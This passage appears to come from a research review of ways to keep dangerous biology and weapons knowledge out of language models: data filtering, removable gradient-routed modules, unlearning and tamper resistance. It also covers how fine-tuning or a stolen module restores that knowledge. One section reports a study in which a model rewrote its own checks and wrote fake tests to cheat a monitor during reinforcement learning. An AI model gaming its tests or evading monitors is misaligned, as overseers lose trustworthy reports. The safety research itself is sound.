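The headline result is a compute slowdown of more than 7,000 times for token removal in the largest model, against about 30 times for document filtering. The slowdown is roughly the inverse of Roland and colleagues' compute ratio:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{\text{compute spent on the filtered model}}{\text{compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss}}$$

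If training the filtered model takes 7,000 hours, an unfiltered model would predict medical text equally well after one hour. If the developer filters whole documents instead, the unfiltered model would need about 233 hours to match the filtered one.

Rathi and Radford give larger models proportionally more text, so compute grows roughly with the square of a model's size. A 7,000-fold difference in compute therefore corresponds to about an 84-fold difference in size, which means the filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters is about as good at medicine as an ordinary one with 22 million. With document filtering, the equivalent is about 330 million. The smallest model in the main experiments has 61 million parameters, so the 7,000 figure seems to depend on extending a trend line beyond the measured points, and I trust its rough magnitude more than its exact value.

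An attacker can bring the subject back with less than 7,000 times as much training. Rathi and Radford measured recovery separately, by fine-tuning each model on medical papers until it matched the unfiltered one. In the largest models, recovery after document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as recovery after RMU, an unlearning method. Recovery took 3 times as many tokens as after RMU when the researchers had used masking, and 13 times as many when they had used removal.

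The figure for document filtering gives some reason to doubt the tenfold advantage over unlearning that *Deep Ignorance* claims. The experiments differ in subject, model size and measure, with one tracking how well models predict medical papers and the other tracking how they answer test questions. But a developer who filters whole documents shouldn't count on that advantage in every subject.

### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

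One objection to filtering is that a model may need to know a subject to recognize and decline questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

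Their explanation is that a filtered model in refusal training only has to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones, which is easy. They also found a weakness that this explanation predicts. Models trained with token filtering were worse than the unfiltered model at telling text on neurology from text on infectious disease. A developer who had filtered out all advanced virology might therefore struggle to make the model treat a clinical question differently from one about altering a virus.

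Filtering also seems better at keeping a model from learning facts than from learning behavior. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) filtered harmful and toxic text out of the training data, among other safety measures. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked models from that project, the filtered one was only slightly harder to fine-tune into giving harmful answers, and it was easier to mislead with a prompt full of bad examples. They suspect that a model can learn insults or a willing tone from almost any text because these require no precise knowledge, whereas a fact about a virus appears in few documents.

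### False alarms and missed documents

A filter's precision is the share of the documents it flags that belong to the subject, and its recall is the share of the subject's documents that it flags. The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* had a recall of 98%. Its precision was 58% on a test set built from labeled papers and their rewritten versions. When O'Brien and colleagues added ordinary web pages, precision fell to 44%, meaning that more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

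The classifier reduced this waste but did not end it. The documents that both stages marked for removal included a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a canceled basketball tournament and a programmer's question about protecting code from copying. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure precision on the real training text, because labeling enough of it would take a huge amount of work, but they think the rate of false alarms is high.

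If 1% of the 410 million web documents were about hazardous biology, a filter with 98% recall would still miss 2% of those, or about 82,000.

At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, found that a classifier can do well on a test and badly as a filter. They compared six ways of spotting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

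$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written instructions, scored highest, at 0.96. A much smaller model that Chen and colleagues had fine-tuned for the job scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run over all the training text, so they used the small model alone and also tried the two in sequence. The sequence failed, as a model trained on its output did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered text. Chen and colleagues think this may be because the test documents were written by language models and didn't look much like real web pages.

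The small classifier alone worked somewhat better. It cut accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on any of the harmless tests. The advertised 33% reduction is relative to guessing, which would score 25%. The unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above that, and filtering removed 2.9 of those points. The unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to begin with, so the result is weak evidence about more capable models. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning or supplied text would restore the knowledge.

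Rathi and Radford tested how labeling errors affect filtering by flipping some of their token labels at random. A small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective, and further rises had progressively smaller effects. A developer can compensate for a poor classifier by filtering more aggressively, but the model then learns other subjects somewhat less well. Gradient routing, the method behind removable modules, is partly intended to work even when some labels are missing.

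### Harmless knowledge that goes with it

Even if every document were labeled correctly, dangerous knowledge would still be entangled with useful knowledge. Chen and colleagues found that an overly strict filter did most of its damage in ordinary chemistry and biology. The documents that O'Brien and colleagues removed included a paper on blood cells in patients with hepatitis B and an encyclopedia entry on combining antibiotics. A hospital might want its model to know about both.

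*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) starts from this problem. Its method leaves hazardous sentences in the training text and puts a special marker in front of them. The model keeps the knowledge and learns to treat it differently. That may suit a hosted model, but it gives up the main advantage filtering has for open weights, because anyone who downloads the model also gets the hazardous knowledge.

Filtering also carries a political risk. *Position* (2026), a paper about the use of alignment methods for censorship, points out that a filter for dangerous biology can just as easily remove a historical event or a viewpoint. Someone who filters a public collection of text can also affect other models trained on it without their developers knowing. Outsiders have trouble checking for this. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering their training data for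 harmful content, but none said precisely what they removed or how well it worked. What developers filter also varies. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for personal data and sexual content and leaves individual harms to future work.

### Protein models trained without viruses

Some AI models for biology learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of prose. Their developers usually publish the weights and have favored data filtering as a safeguard. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the training data for the genome model Evo 2 leaves out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The training data for the protein model ESM3-open leaves out a large set of viral proteins.

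Leaving viral proteins out of ESM3-open's training data substantially weakened its predictions about mutations in those proteins and did little harm elsewhere. But nobody had tested how well this safeguard withstands fine-tuning in biological models, or how that changes with model size. Maiwald and colleagues therefore trained protein models with and without the viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Such a model reads a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and learns to fill in missing letters. It can then help to predict how a mutation will affect the protein.

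Filtering limited how much performance on viral proteins improved with model size, but barely affected performance on other proteins. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, compared with 99% as much for other proteins.

This average combines very uneven results. Most of the loss was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. For the family that includes influenza, the filter made almost no difference to mutation predictions across nine sets of laboratory measurements. By that measure, the filter would do very little to keep knowledge of influenza out of a model.

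Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the largest model's performance for only $47 to $79 of computing time. The cost rose with model size, even as a share of the original training cost, which is the opposite of what Rathi and Radford found in language models. But there is much less reason here to hope that suitable training material will be hard to find, because the viral proteins came from a public database. Maiwald and colleagues also cite work in which fine-tuning Evo 2 on the excluded viral genomes improved some of its dual-use abilities.

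### Whether larger models can work out what is missing

A capable enough model might work out a filtered subject from related material, or learn it from the few documents that the filter missed. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, did something like the second when it learned some basic French from short phrases scattered through English documents. Rathi and Radford warn that filtering could become less effective again in much larger models for this reason.

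In the measurements so far, however, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with model size in both the medical and protein experiments. Maiwald and colleagues report that Roland and colleagues saw the same trend in language models of up to 5 billion parameters. All of these models are tiny by current standards, and none of the experiments tested models that reason at length before they answer.

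The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens because unfiltered models improve faster with size, but filtered models improve too. The slowdown is a comparison between the two, whereas safety depends on how much the filtered model can do. If that keeps rising with size, a large enough filtered model could still reach a level that worries its developer, even if it trails far behind the unfiltered version.

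Rathi and Radford think filtering the training data would still be useful even then, at least for hosted models. A model that has to work out the dangerous subject step by step writes out a lot of reasoning, which gives a post-hoc filter much more to catch.

### One set of capabilities per training run

With filtering alone, the developer with three kinds of customer would need three training runs. Rathi and Radford suggest a cheaper approach, in which the developer trains a filtered model for the public, then continues training a copy of it on the removed text for approved users.

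Rathi and Radford think this is practical because filtering matters most early in training. When they began filtering only after 40% of training had passed, it was around ten times less effective. They infer that a developer could put a subject back fairly efficiently, while an attacker would still find it expensive. But both would be doing the same thing, so the developer's advantage would be better text and more computing power. Rathi and Radford did not train a model this way, and a laboratory would want to know whether adding virology text late makes its copy as capable as a model that had the text from the start.

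## Experiments that train dangerous knowledge into removable modules

Removable modules let a developer train a model on everything, including dangerous text, and decide afterwards which copies should keep the dangerous capability. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced the underlying technique in *Gradient Routing* (2024).

### Choosing which weights learn

After each prediction in training, an algorithm works backward through the network and calculates a gradient for each weight, which is how much the error would change if that weight changed a little. Normally, every weight is then adjusted using its gradient. Gradient routing blocks some of the gradients, depending on what the text is about, without changing the prediction.

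Cloud and colleagues tried this on a model with 28 million parameters that learned to write children's stories. Their forget domain was the fifth of the stories that mentioned a forest, a tree or a woodland. They added neurons to the model and steered what it learned from forest stories into them. After training, they deleted those neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on other stories to repair the damage.

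When the researchers labeled only some of the forest stories, a filter could remove only those, so the model still learned about forests from the rest. With gradient routing, deleting the extra neurons also removed much of what the model had learned from the unlabeled stories. A forum post, *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, gives approximate figures for when half the stories were labeled. Routing raised the prediction loss on forest stories by about 0.5, and filtering by about 0.3.

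Routing also made the model worse at other stories, and routing more text did more damage. When every forest story had a label, the filtered model was the hardest to retrain. After a correction for the general damage, routing made the model no harder to retrain than RMU, an unlearning method, did.

In a larger model, Cloud and colleagues routed a single word, "California", to a single number in the model's internal activity. After training, the words most closely tied to that number also included related place names they had not routed, such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

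They then tried virology in a model with 700 million parameters, routing 20 words and word fragments, such as "virus", "influenza" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons badly damaged the model, raising its loss by 1.9 on ordinary web text and by 1.7 on hazardous biology papers. After a short round of training on web text to repair the model, and retraining on two of the papers, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on the papers but only 0.03 above it on web text. So the neurons did hold some knowledge of virology, but retraining on only two papers is a very weak attack.

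### Reserving neurons for biology

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, made the routing both stricter and less damaging. The earlier method blocked the error signal on its way back through the network, which distorted what earlier layers learned and still let some of the other weights learn from the forget domain. Shilov and colleagues calculate every gradient as usual and only then set some of them to zero. Leaving aside refinements in the training algorithm, each weight *w* changes like this:

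$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, m(x) \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here *L* is the error, *η* is the learning rate, and *m*(*x*) is 1 if text *x* may update the weight and 0 otherwise. The method is called Selective Gradient Masking. The developer reserves a few neurons and attention heads in every layer for the forget domain and sorts the training text into three groups.

| Training text | Weights that predict it | Weights that learn from it |
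|---|---|---|
| Labeled as the forget domain | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Confidently labeled as something else | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Unlabeled | All | All |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The rest of the network still works because it was trained without those weights on text confidently labeled as not containing the dangerous knowledge.

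Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and made biology the forget domain. Wikipedia's own classifier gave each article one topic, so any biology in an article on medicine or chemistry went unlabeled. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons for biology. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles (the weak filter) and another that also left out articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment (the strict filter).

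The researchers converted each model's loss into the compute that an ordinary model would need to match it. After deletion, the masked model predicted biology only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1% of the compute, compared with 4% and 5% for the two filtered models. On medicine, chemistry and the environment, masking wasted 38% of the compute, compared with 7% for the weak filter and 67% for the strict one. On general subjects, masking wasted 5% or 6% (the paper gives both figures), while both filtered models did better than the ordinary one because they used the freed training time on general articles.

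The result of the recovery test is more impressive. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as the ordinary model did. This took 13 million tokens of biology for the RMU model, 85 million for the weakly filtered model, and 92 million for both the strictly filtered model and the masked model. The whole original training set contained only about 137 million tokens of biology, so an attacker trying to restore the masked model's knowledge would have had to supply roughly two-thirds as much.

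Some of the knowledge seemed to come back easily. When Shilov and colleagues compared the masked model with a weakly filtered one of equal general ability, the masked model relearned biology faster at first, then slowed to the filtered model's pace. They suspect that deletion removed part of the knowledge only superficially.

A bigger problem for anyone who wanted to use both versions was that the masked model was bad at biology even before deletion. So few weights had been allowed to learn biology that 85% of the compute was wasted, and a vetted laboratory would have no use for the model. When Shilov and colleagues reserved more neurons for biology and let some shared weights learn from it too, the waste fell to 30% before deletion and was still 88% afterward.

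### A core with modules that switch on and off

Roland and colleagues set out to make both versions good, and for several subjects at once. Their method is called GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Each layer of the transformer keeps its usual block of neurons, the core, and gains one small module for each dual-use subject. The layer adds up their outputs:

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i=2}^{N} m_i \, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

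*E*<sub>1</sub> is the core, which is always on. The other *E*<sub>*i*</sub> are the modules, and each *m*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. If the virology model had one clinical and one laboratory module, the public version would run with both off, the hospitals' version with only the clinical module on, and the laboratories' version with both on.

When the training text is about virology, the core and the virology module predict it together. The module always learns from it, but the core and the other shared weights, such as attention, learn from it only with a certain probability, which Roland and colleagues call auxiliary spread. When the text is general, the core predicts it and learns from it. With another probability, called core robustness, one randomly chosen module also helps predict the text and learns from it.

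To measure the effect of these two settings they used the compute ratio, the fraction of its training after which an ordinary model matched the model under test. They fit the ordinary model's learning curve with a power law, in which the loss after *s* steps is roughly *As*<sup>−*α*</sup>. (The full version also shifts *s* by a constant.) The *A* cancels out, which leaves:

$$\text{compute ratio} \approx \left(\frac{\text{final loss of the ordinary model}}{\text{loss of the tested model}}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

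Suppose *α* is 0.1 for virology, the ordinary model finishes with a loss of 2.50, and the model without its virology module has a loss of 2.68. The ratio is (2.50/2.68)<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.50. The 7% increase in loss is equivalent to undoing half the model's training, because small improvements late in training take a great deal of compute.

Raising auxiliary spread makes the model more competent but isolates knowledge in the modules less well. In a test on children's stories, raising it from 0 to 1 lifted the compute ratio from 0.88 to 1.04 on topics whose module was on. It also lifted the ratio from 0.69 to 0.89 on topics whose module was off, because the core had learned those topics too.

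Intermediate values of core robustness keep general performance steady, with a ratio of about 0.93 on general stories whether every module is off or one is on. At 0, the ratio was 0.98 with every module off and 0.87 with one on, because the modules had never been trained on general text and interfered. At 1, the core depended on having a module on, and the ratio fell to 0.79 with every module off.

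Anthropic's short account of GRAM describes the shared weights as frozen while the model learns from virology text. In the main experiment on real text, however, auxiliary spread was 0.5, so the shared weights were frozen for only about half of the specialist text. Deleting the module still worked about as well as filtering that text out of the training data, presumably because the module predicted most of it and left the shared weights little to learn.

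### From children's stories to scientific papers

For the story test, Roland and colleagues trained a model with 26 million parameters on about two million stories sorted into 48 topics. They gave four of the topics a module each. They compared this approach with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the topic it should forget.

Roland and colleagues also tried LoRA adapters. Training an adapter takes fewer resources than full fine-tuning because the developer freezes the model and trains only a pair of thin matrices beside each large weight matrix. For this comparison, they trained a base model on general stories only and then added one adapter per topic. Removing an adapter leaves a model that was never trained on that adapter's topic. Rathi and Radford similarly suggest training a copy of a filtered model on a removed subject, but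 with adapters every version can share one set of base weights.

The figures below are compute ratios, averaged over the different combinations of topics.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
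| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM almost matched the filtered models, while a little fine-tuning reversed nearly all of MaxEnt's effect. The stories also show the effect of turning a module off. In one prompt, a boy called Samuel wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound. The model wrote about a small, glowing alien in the yard when the alien module was on, and about tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

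The second experiment used real text and a model with 800 million parameters. The general text was web pages, computer code and scientific papers. The four dual-use subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a little-used programming language that stood in for specialized code. Each subject had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total, and its own module of 49 million parameters.

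Deleting a module again removed knowledge of its subject about as well as filtering did, and the model's performance on general text stayed close to that of an ordinary model. With the virology module on, the model's compute ratio on virology was 0.98. In a few sample sentences, deletion raised the loss mostly on specialist words such as "latency" and "viral", and hardly at all on grammatical words. Roland and colleagues could also turn a module partly on by multiplying its output by a number between 0 and 1. Performance on the subject rose smoothly as the number increased, with no effect on general text.

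Filtering took five training runs to produce the five versions they compared: one with none of the subjects and one for each subject alone. GRAM produced all five with the compute of one ordinary run, which is the source of the advertised fivefold saving. Four modules allow 16 combinations, as Roland and colleagues point out in their summary, so the saving could be larger. It depends on how many versions a developer wants, and would be threefold for a developer that needs one version for each of three kinds of customer.

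### Seven sizes of model

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text. At every size, GRAM and the LoRA adapters produced results close to those of filtering. As in the other filtering experiments, the gap on removed subjects widened as the models grew, although larger models still did better on those subjects than smaller ones.

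The two largest model sizes had only one run each. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's score on retained virology jumped above the trend. Roland and colleagues attribute this to a change in how they combined gradients at that size.

They also report that larger models were harder to retrain, but much of that result comes from how they set up the test. They gave every model the same 512 passages from each removed subject, about half a million tokens. This was more than a fifth of the text on the subject in the smallest model's original training data, but only about 0.2% of that in the largest model's. An attacker with a fixed amount of text would face the same growing gap, but one with a scientific library could use more text to retrain larger models.

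### Adapters do nearly as well

When every label is present, GRAM and LoRA adapters perform about equally well overall. In both the story test and a single comparison at 200 million parameters, the adapters gave better removal and GRAM gave better performance on what it kept. At 200 million parameters, the ratio on removed subjects was 0.61 with adapters and 0.69 with GRAM, and on the retained subject it was 0.90 with adapters and 1.11 with GRAM.

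The two methods differ more when a customer needs several subjects at once. GRAM did as well on virology with all four modules on as with only the virology module, though it had never trained with all four together. Switching on all four adapters in the other method made the model worse at everything. The results hardly changed when Roland and colleagues used adapters as GRAM's modules, or replaced the other method's adapters with extra neurons, so the differences seem to come from when and how the modules learn rather than what they are made of.

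A developer who has good labels and wants only one or two extra versions may therefore prefer adapters, which need no change to pretraining. The main argument for taking the extra trouble to use GRAM is how it performs when labels are missing.

### Why missing labels do less harm

Cloud and colleagues proposed an explanation they call absorption. Labeled text on virology teaches the virology module to predict virology. When the model trains on unlabeled virology text, the module is on and already predicts much of it correctly. That leaves only a small error to correct, so the rest of the network learns little from the text.

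The failure of an older design, DEMix, fits this explanation. DEMix also gives each subject its own module, but only one module in each layer is active at a time. Unlabeled forest stories went to the general module, with no forest module active beside it to absorb the knowledge. Deleting the forest module therefore didn't remove that knowledge unless every forest story had been labeled.

Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption more directly, in a model trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. Even with the masking turned off, Spanish text changed the weights reserved for Spanish much more than English text did. In one run they left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabeled. The rest of the network learned as much Spanish from those tokens as an ordinary model would have from 965,000, a leak of less than 1%. The leak shrank as the models grew from 8 million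 to 64 million parameters. But English and Spanish share few words, so they are much easier to keep apart than virology and the rest of biology.

Roland and colleagues tested GRAM with half the labels missing, in a 400-million-parameter model. All modules were on for unlabeled text and learned from it. GRAM's compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA adapters, which had to treat unlabeled text as general. On general text, GRAM's ratio was 0.96 and filtering's was 0.99. To get good results, the researchers had to shrink each module to an eighth of its usual size relative to the ordinary network.

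This is strong evidence against relying on a filter that misses half of the dangerous text, but real filters can miss much less. The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* missed only 2% of the hazardous documents in its test set. Shilov and colleagues' bilingual test is closer to this low miss rate. With only 1% of the Spanish unlabeled, their method still removed more Spanish than filtering did for a given level of English, but their fully trained model was only about as good at English as the filtered model was after 80% of its training.

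Perhaps the more realistic benefit is that the developer doesn't have to choose between keeping and removing a doubtful document. It can train on the document without a label and let training determine whether the contents are stored in the removable module or the rest of the network.

Roland and colleagues removed labels at random, but a real classifier makes systematic mistakes. It might miss every document that describes a technique in unusual terms, and the module would then get no training on documents of that kind. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested routing with systematic mistakes in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, but their aim was to stop models from learning to cheat during reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training reinforces the attempts that earn a high score.

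In their main test, a model with 8 billion parameters solved arithmetic puzzles by writing code and the test that checked it. The model could cheat by writing a fake test, which their monitor caught, or in subtler ways that the monitor always missed. When they penalized the cheating that the monitor caught, the model stopped writing fake tests and instead removed one of the puzzle's rules from the test in about 26% of attempts. When they routed training on the caught attempts into a disposable module and then deleted the module, all kinds of cheating fell almost to zero.

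This result is encouraging for anyone who has to work with a flawed classifier. But the subtler kinds of cheating never developed during that training, probably because the removable module was already earning the reward by easier means. With virology text, a model that has learned one technique can still reduce its error by learning the next.

### How much knowledge is left

A compute ratio of 0.60 is far above 0. With *α* at 0.1, as in the example above, a model with that ratio has a loss only 5% higher than the ordinary model's. Part of the gap from 0 is unavoidable, since filtered models also score well above 0. Nobody can tell from the ratio whether the remaining knowledge would help someone alter a virus.

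Neither group tested its models on answering questions. Shilov and colleagues say their models were too small for WMDP to give meaningful results, and Roland and colleagues acknowledge that prediction loss may be an incomplete measure. Filtering has better evidence from question answering, since O'Brien and colleagues showed that it lowered WMDP scores toward the level of random guessing.

The recovery test for GRAM was also lenient, because it allowed fine-tuning on only half a million tokens of text, though with up to 200 passes over them. Shilov and colleagues continued their test until the knowledge had fully returned, so it is better evidence of how well a method resists recovery, but it involved a smaller model, a simpler method and a broad school subject. Nobody has yet tested GRAM against an attack comparable to the one O'Brien and colleagues used on their filtered models.

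Another gap is post-training, the stage in which a developer turns a model that predicts text into an assistant that follows instructions. If the developer trains the whole model on conversations about viruses, the shared weights may pick up what pretraining kept out of them. Roland and colleagues did not study this and say the effect could go either way. Ward and colleagues have since shown that routing can work during post-training in the 8-billion-parameter model and in a 32-billion-parameter model that they fine-tuned on coding transcripts. But they added new modules to models that were already pretrained, so their work doesn't show whether a virology module from pretraining would stay separate.

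Anthropic says it is not sure it will ever use GRAM in a production model. Roland and colleagues admit that building GRAM into a production system would take significant effort, and that developers may prefer to avoid the complexity.

### Switching modules for customers

A developer that hosts the model can keep every module on its servers and switch them on or off for each customer, but one that publishes the weights has to delete the dangerous modules first. These two uses require different evidence.

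*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes a permission system for hosted models. The developer sorts sensitive topics into categories by subject and risk, and users can get access to a category by passing a check, which is stricter for riskier topics. A classifier identifies which category an answer belongs to. With a module for each category, the developer could enforce the same permissions inside the model.

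Huang and Singh (2026), in *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, built a switch of this kind in a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. They added private experts to two layers and trained only those experts, on examples of using software tools. The customer's account determines whether the model may use the private experts, and the prompt cannot change this. In 64 test scenarios, many of them attempts to get around the switch, the system denied access 96 times, and no private expert ran in any of those cases. A conventional adapter behind a similar switch still ran 1,225 times when it should have been off.

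But a reliable switch is useful only if the rest of the model lacks the capability. On one test of tool use, Huang and Singh's model scored 56% without the private experts and 61% with them. On another, it scored 51% without them and 72% with them, and on a third the experts made almost no difference. Huang and Singh claim only that a blocked request never runs the private weights. They added their experts to a finished model that could already use tools. GRAM gives a developer more reason to expect that the rest of the model lacks the capability, because the module is present while the model first learns the subject.

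The developer of a hosted model needs the module to work well when it is on, which is a reason to choose a fairly high auxiliary spread. Resistance to fine-tuning matters less, because customers can't retrain the weights unless the developer offers that as a service.

### Deleting modules before publication

For an open release, the priorities are reversed. The module doesn't need to work well, and downloaders can fine-tune the remaining model indefinitely. The developer should set auxiliary spread low and accept a somewhat weaker model. If the developer wants only the open model, it could instead filter the dangerous text out of the training data, which has better evidence behind it and requires no new training method.

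Modules are more attractive to a developer that wants to publish one version and host another, but they create a weakness that separate training runs would avoid. Because the published core and the secret modules are trained together, a thief who stole only the virology module could attach it to the published weights and have the complete model. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, that module was about 6% of the size of the whole network. The developer would need to guard this small file as closely as it guards its best model. LoRA adapters have the same weakness.

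### How finely knowledge can be divided

In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) object that giving every source its own module scales badly, since the network grows with each source, and prevents the model from learning across sources. This is a fair criticism of some earlier designs, but it applies less to GRAM, whose core is always on and learns from everything to some extent.

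Their alternative assigns each source random neurons from a shared pool. In a billion-parameter model, each of about six million Wikipedia articles was assigned 100 neurons per layer from a pool of 8,000, and another 500 neurons were active for every article. Facts found in only one article collected in that article's neurons, and turning those neurons off removed most of those facts. Facts that appeared in several articles stayed, as they would have if the model had been retrained without the article.

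That is ideal for a publisher who wants one article removed, but it could be a problem for dangerous knowledge. A laboratory technique should be removed completely, but one described in five papers would survive the removal of any one of them. The developer would have to treat all five papers as a single source. Ghosal and colleagues treated the Harry Potter books this way, and the removal withstood retraining that reversed an ordinary unlearning method in fewer than ten steps.

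Nobody has tried to divide a subject like virology into a clinical part and a laboratory part, as the developer with three kinds of customer would need to do. Roland and colleagues studied four subjects that are far apart and reported a single figure for all general text, so any damage to harmless biology would be hard to see. Shilov and colleagues looked at neighboring subjects and found a 38% loss in medicine, chemistry and the environment, which is the best available indication of what a hospital might lose.

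The most serious objection to both modules and filtering is that dangerous capabilities may be entangled with general knowledge. Anthropic says that some dual-use capabilities may be so entangled that no method can separate them cleanly. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing a capability may necessarily harm whatever is entangled with it. They claim only that routing could do less harm than a filter broad enough to remove the same capability, because routing would remove a narrower set of abilities.

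### Modules or a filter

The forum post mentioned earlier gives three reasons to prefer routing to filtering: it still works when some labels are missing, it produces many versions of the model from one training run, and it puts dangerous knowledge in a known place where the developer can watch for its use. With 16 categories, filtering would take 65,536 training runs to cover every combination. No developer would want that many, but even a second run is expensive. The developer can monitor the module only while it is still in the model, so the third reason applies to hosted models and not to open ones.

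One reply to the post was that leading companies care most about performance, where routing does worse, and that for open-weight models there was much better evidence that filtering resists retraining. The recovery results that Shilov and colleagues published later partly answer the second point. On performance, losing 5% or 6% of the compute in a $200 million training run would cost $10 million to $12 million. That is well worth it for a developer that would otherwise pay for a second run, but not for one that wants only a single restricted model.

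Another commenter expected the knowledge to leak into the rest of the model. Gradients pass back through the module to earlier layers, which could also learn the subject. Selective Gradient Masking prevents this for labeled text, because that text doesn't update any shared weights. GRAM allows it whenever auxiliary spread is above 0, so a developer has to measure the leakage rather than assume the design prevents it.

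Like filtering, modules also offer weak protection when an attacker puts the dangerous information in the prompt. One answer to this objection, posted under Roland and colleagues' LessWrong post, was that the attacker would have to give the model a lot of virology, which the developer of a hosted model could notice.

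## Experiments that change a model after it has been trained

Filtering and removable modules both have to be in place before pretraining begins, but a developer may discover a danger only when it tests the finished model. Tests might show, for example, that the virology model knows far more about altering viruses than anyone expected. The developer would much rather change the existing weights than pay for another training run on cleaner data, which Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, call impractical given the size of the training sets.

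### Scrambling one subject

The usual starting point is RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which the designers of WMDP published together with the test. It works on hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token and passes from layer to layer. RMU fine-tunes the model so that dangerous text produces meaningless hidden states, while other text produces the same ones as before. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, write the quantity that training tries to make small as a sum of two terms:

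$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{t \in \text{forget}} \left\| h(t) - c\,u \right\|^2 + \alpha \, \mathbb{E}_{t \in \text{retain}} \left\| h(t) - h_0(t) \right\|^2$$

Here *h*(*t*) is the hidden state of token *t* at one chosen layer, and *h*<sub>0</sub>(*t*) is its value before the change. The vector *u* is a fixed random direction, and *c* sets how far to push along it. The forget term is zero when every virology token has the same hidden state, *cu*, which leaves the later layers with no information about the virology text. The retain term is zero when the hidden states for all other text are the same as before the change.

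The number *α* sets the balance between keeping ordinary tokens' hidden states unchanged and moving those of virology tokens to a target. Jin and colleagues set it to 634 for one model, Qwen3.5. At that value, shifting an ordinary token's hidden state by one unit is penalized as much as leaving a virology token about 25 units short of its target, so training prioritizes preserving the model's general abilities.

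RMU works well on tests. In a version of Qwen3.5 with 35 billion parameters and 40 layers, it changed only three layers. The model's score on the biology part of WMDP fell from 83.2% to 44.1%, while its MMLU score stayed at 82.4%. But the other 37 layers kept their original weights, and presumably much of the biology knowledge stored in them.

### Removed or only hidden

Deeb and Roger designed a test to tell whether a fact is still in a model's weights. If a model has forgotten that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, its weights would be much the same as if the true year had been 1949. If it only hides the date, the weights would differ between the two cases, and an attacker might be able to exploit the difference.

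Researchers assembled sets of facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of major events in the 20th century. They applied unlearning to an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, targeting every fact in a set, then retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on another 157. Retraining couldn't teach the model those 157 facts, so any accuracy above chance must have come from knowledge that unlearning had left in the weights.

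The retrained models recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy with every unlearning method that had left their other abilities nearly intact, whether RMU or one of two alternatives. Most of the supposedly erased facts were therefore still in the model. Deeb and Roger also found signs that unlearning looks more robust when the model learned the facts in recent fine-tuning instead of in pretraining, which is a reason for caution about studies that teach a model invented facts and then remove them.

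### Training against a simulated attacker

If fine-tuning undoes a safeguard, a developer can try to make the safeguard harder to undo. In tamper-resistant training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning, measures how well it worked, and adjusts the weights so that the same attack would work less well next time. Another part of the training objective protects the model's general ability. A well-known version is called TAR. (SpecDef, the method that makes weights slow to retrain, has a similar purpose but does not simulate an attack.)

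Each research group used to test its own defense with its own methods, often with flattering results. Papers commonly report that defenses resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but outside testers have found that the best ones last several hundred. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran the same nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five with published defenses.

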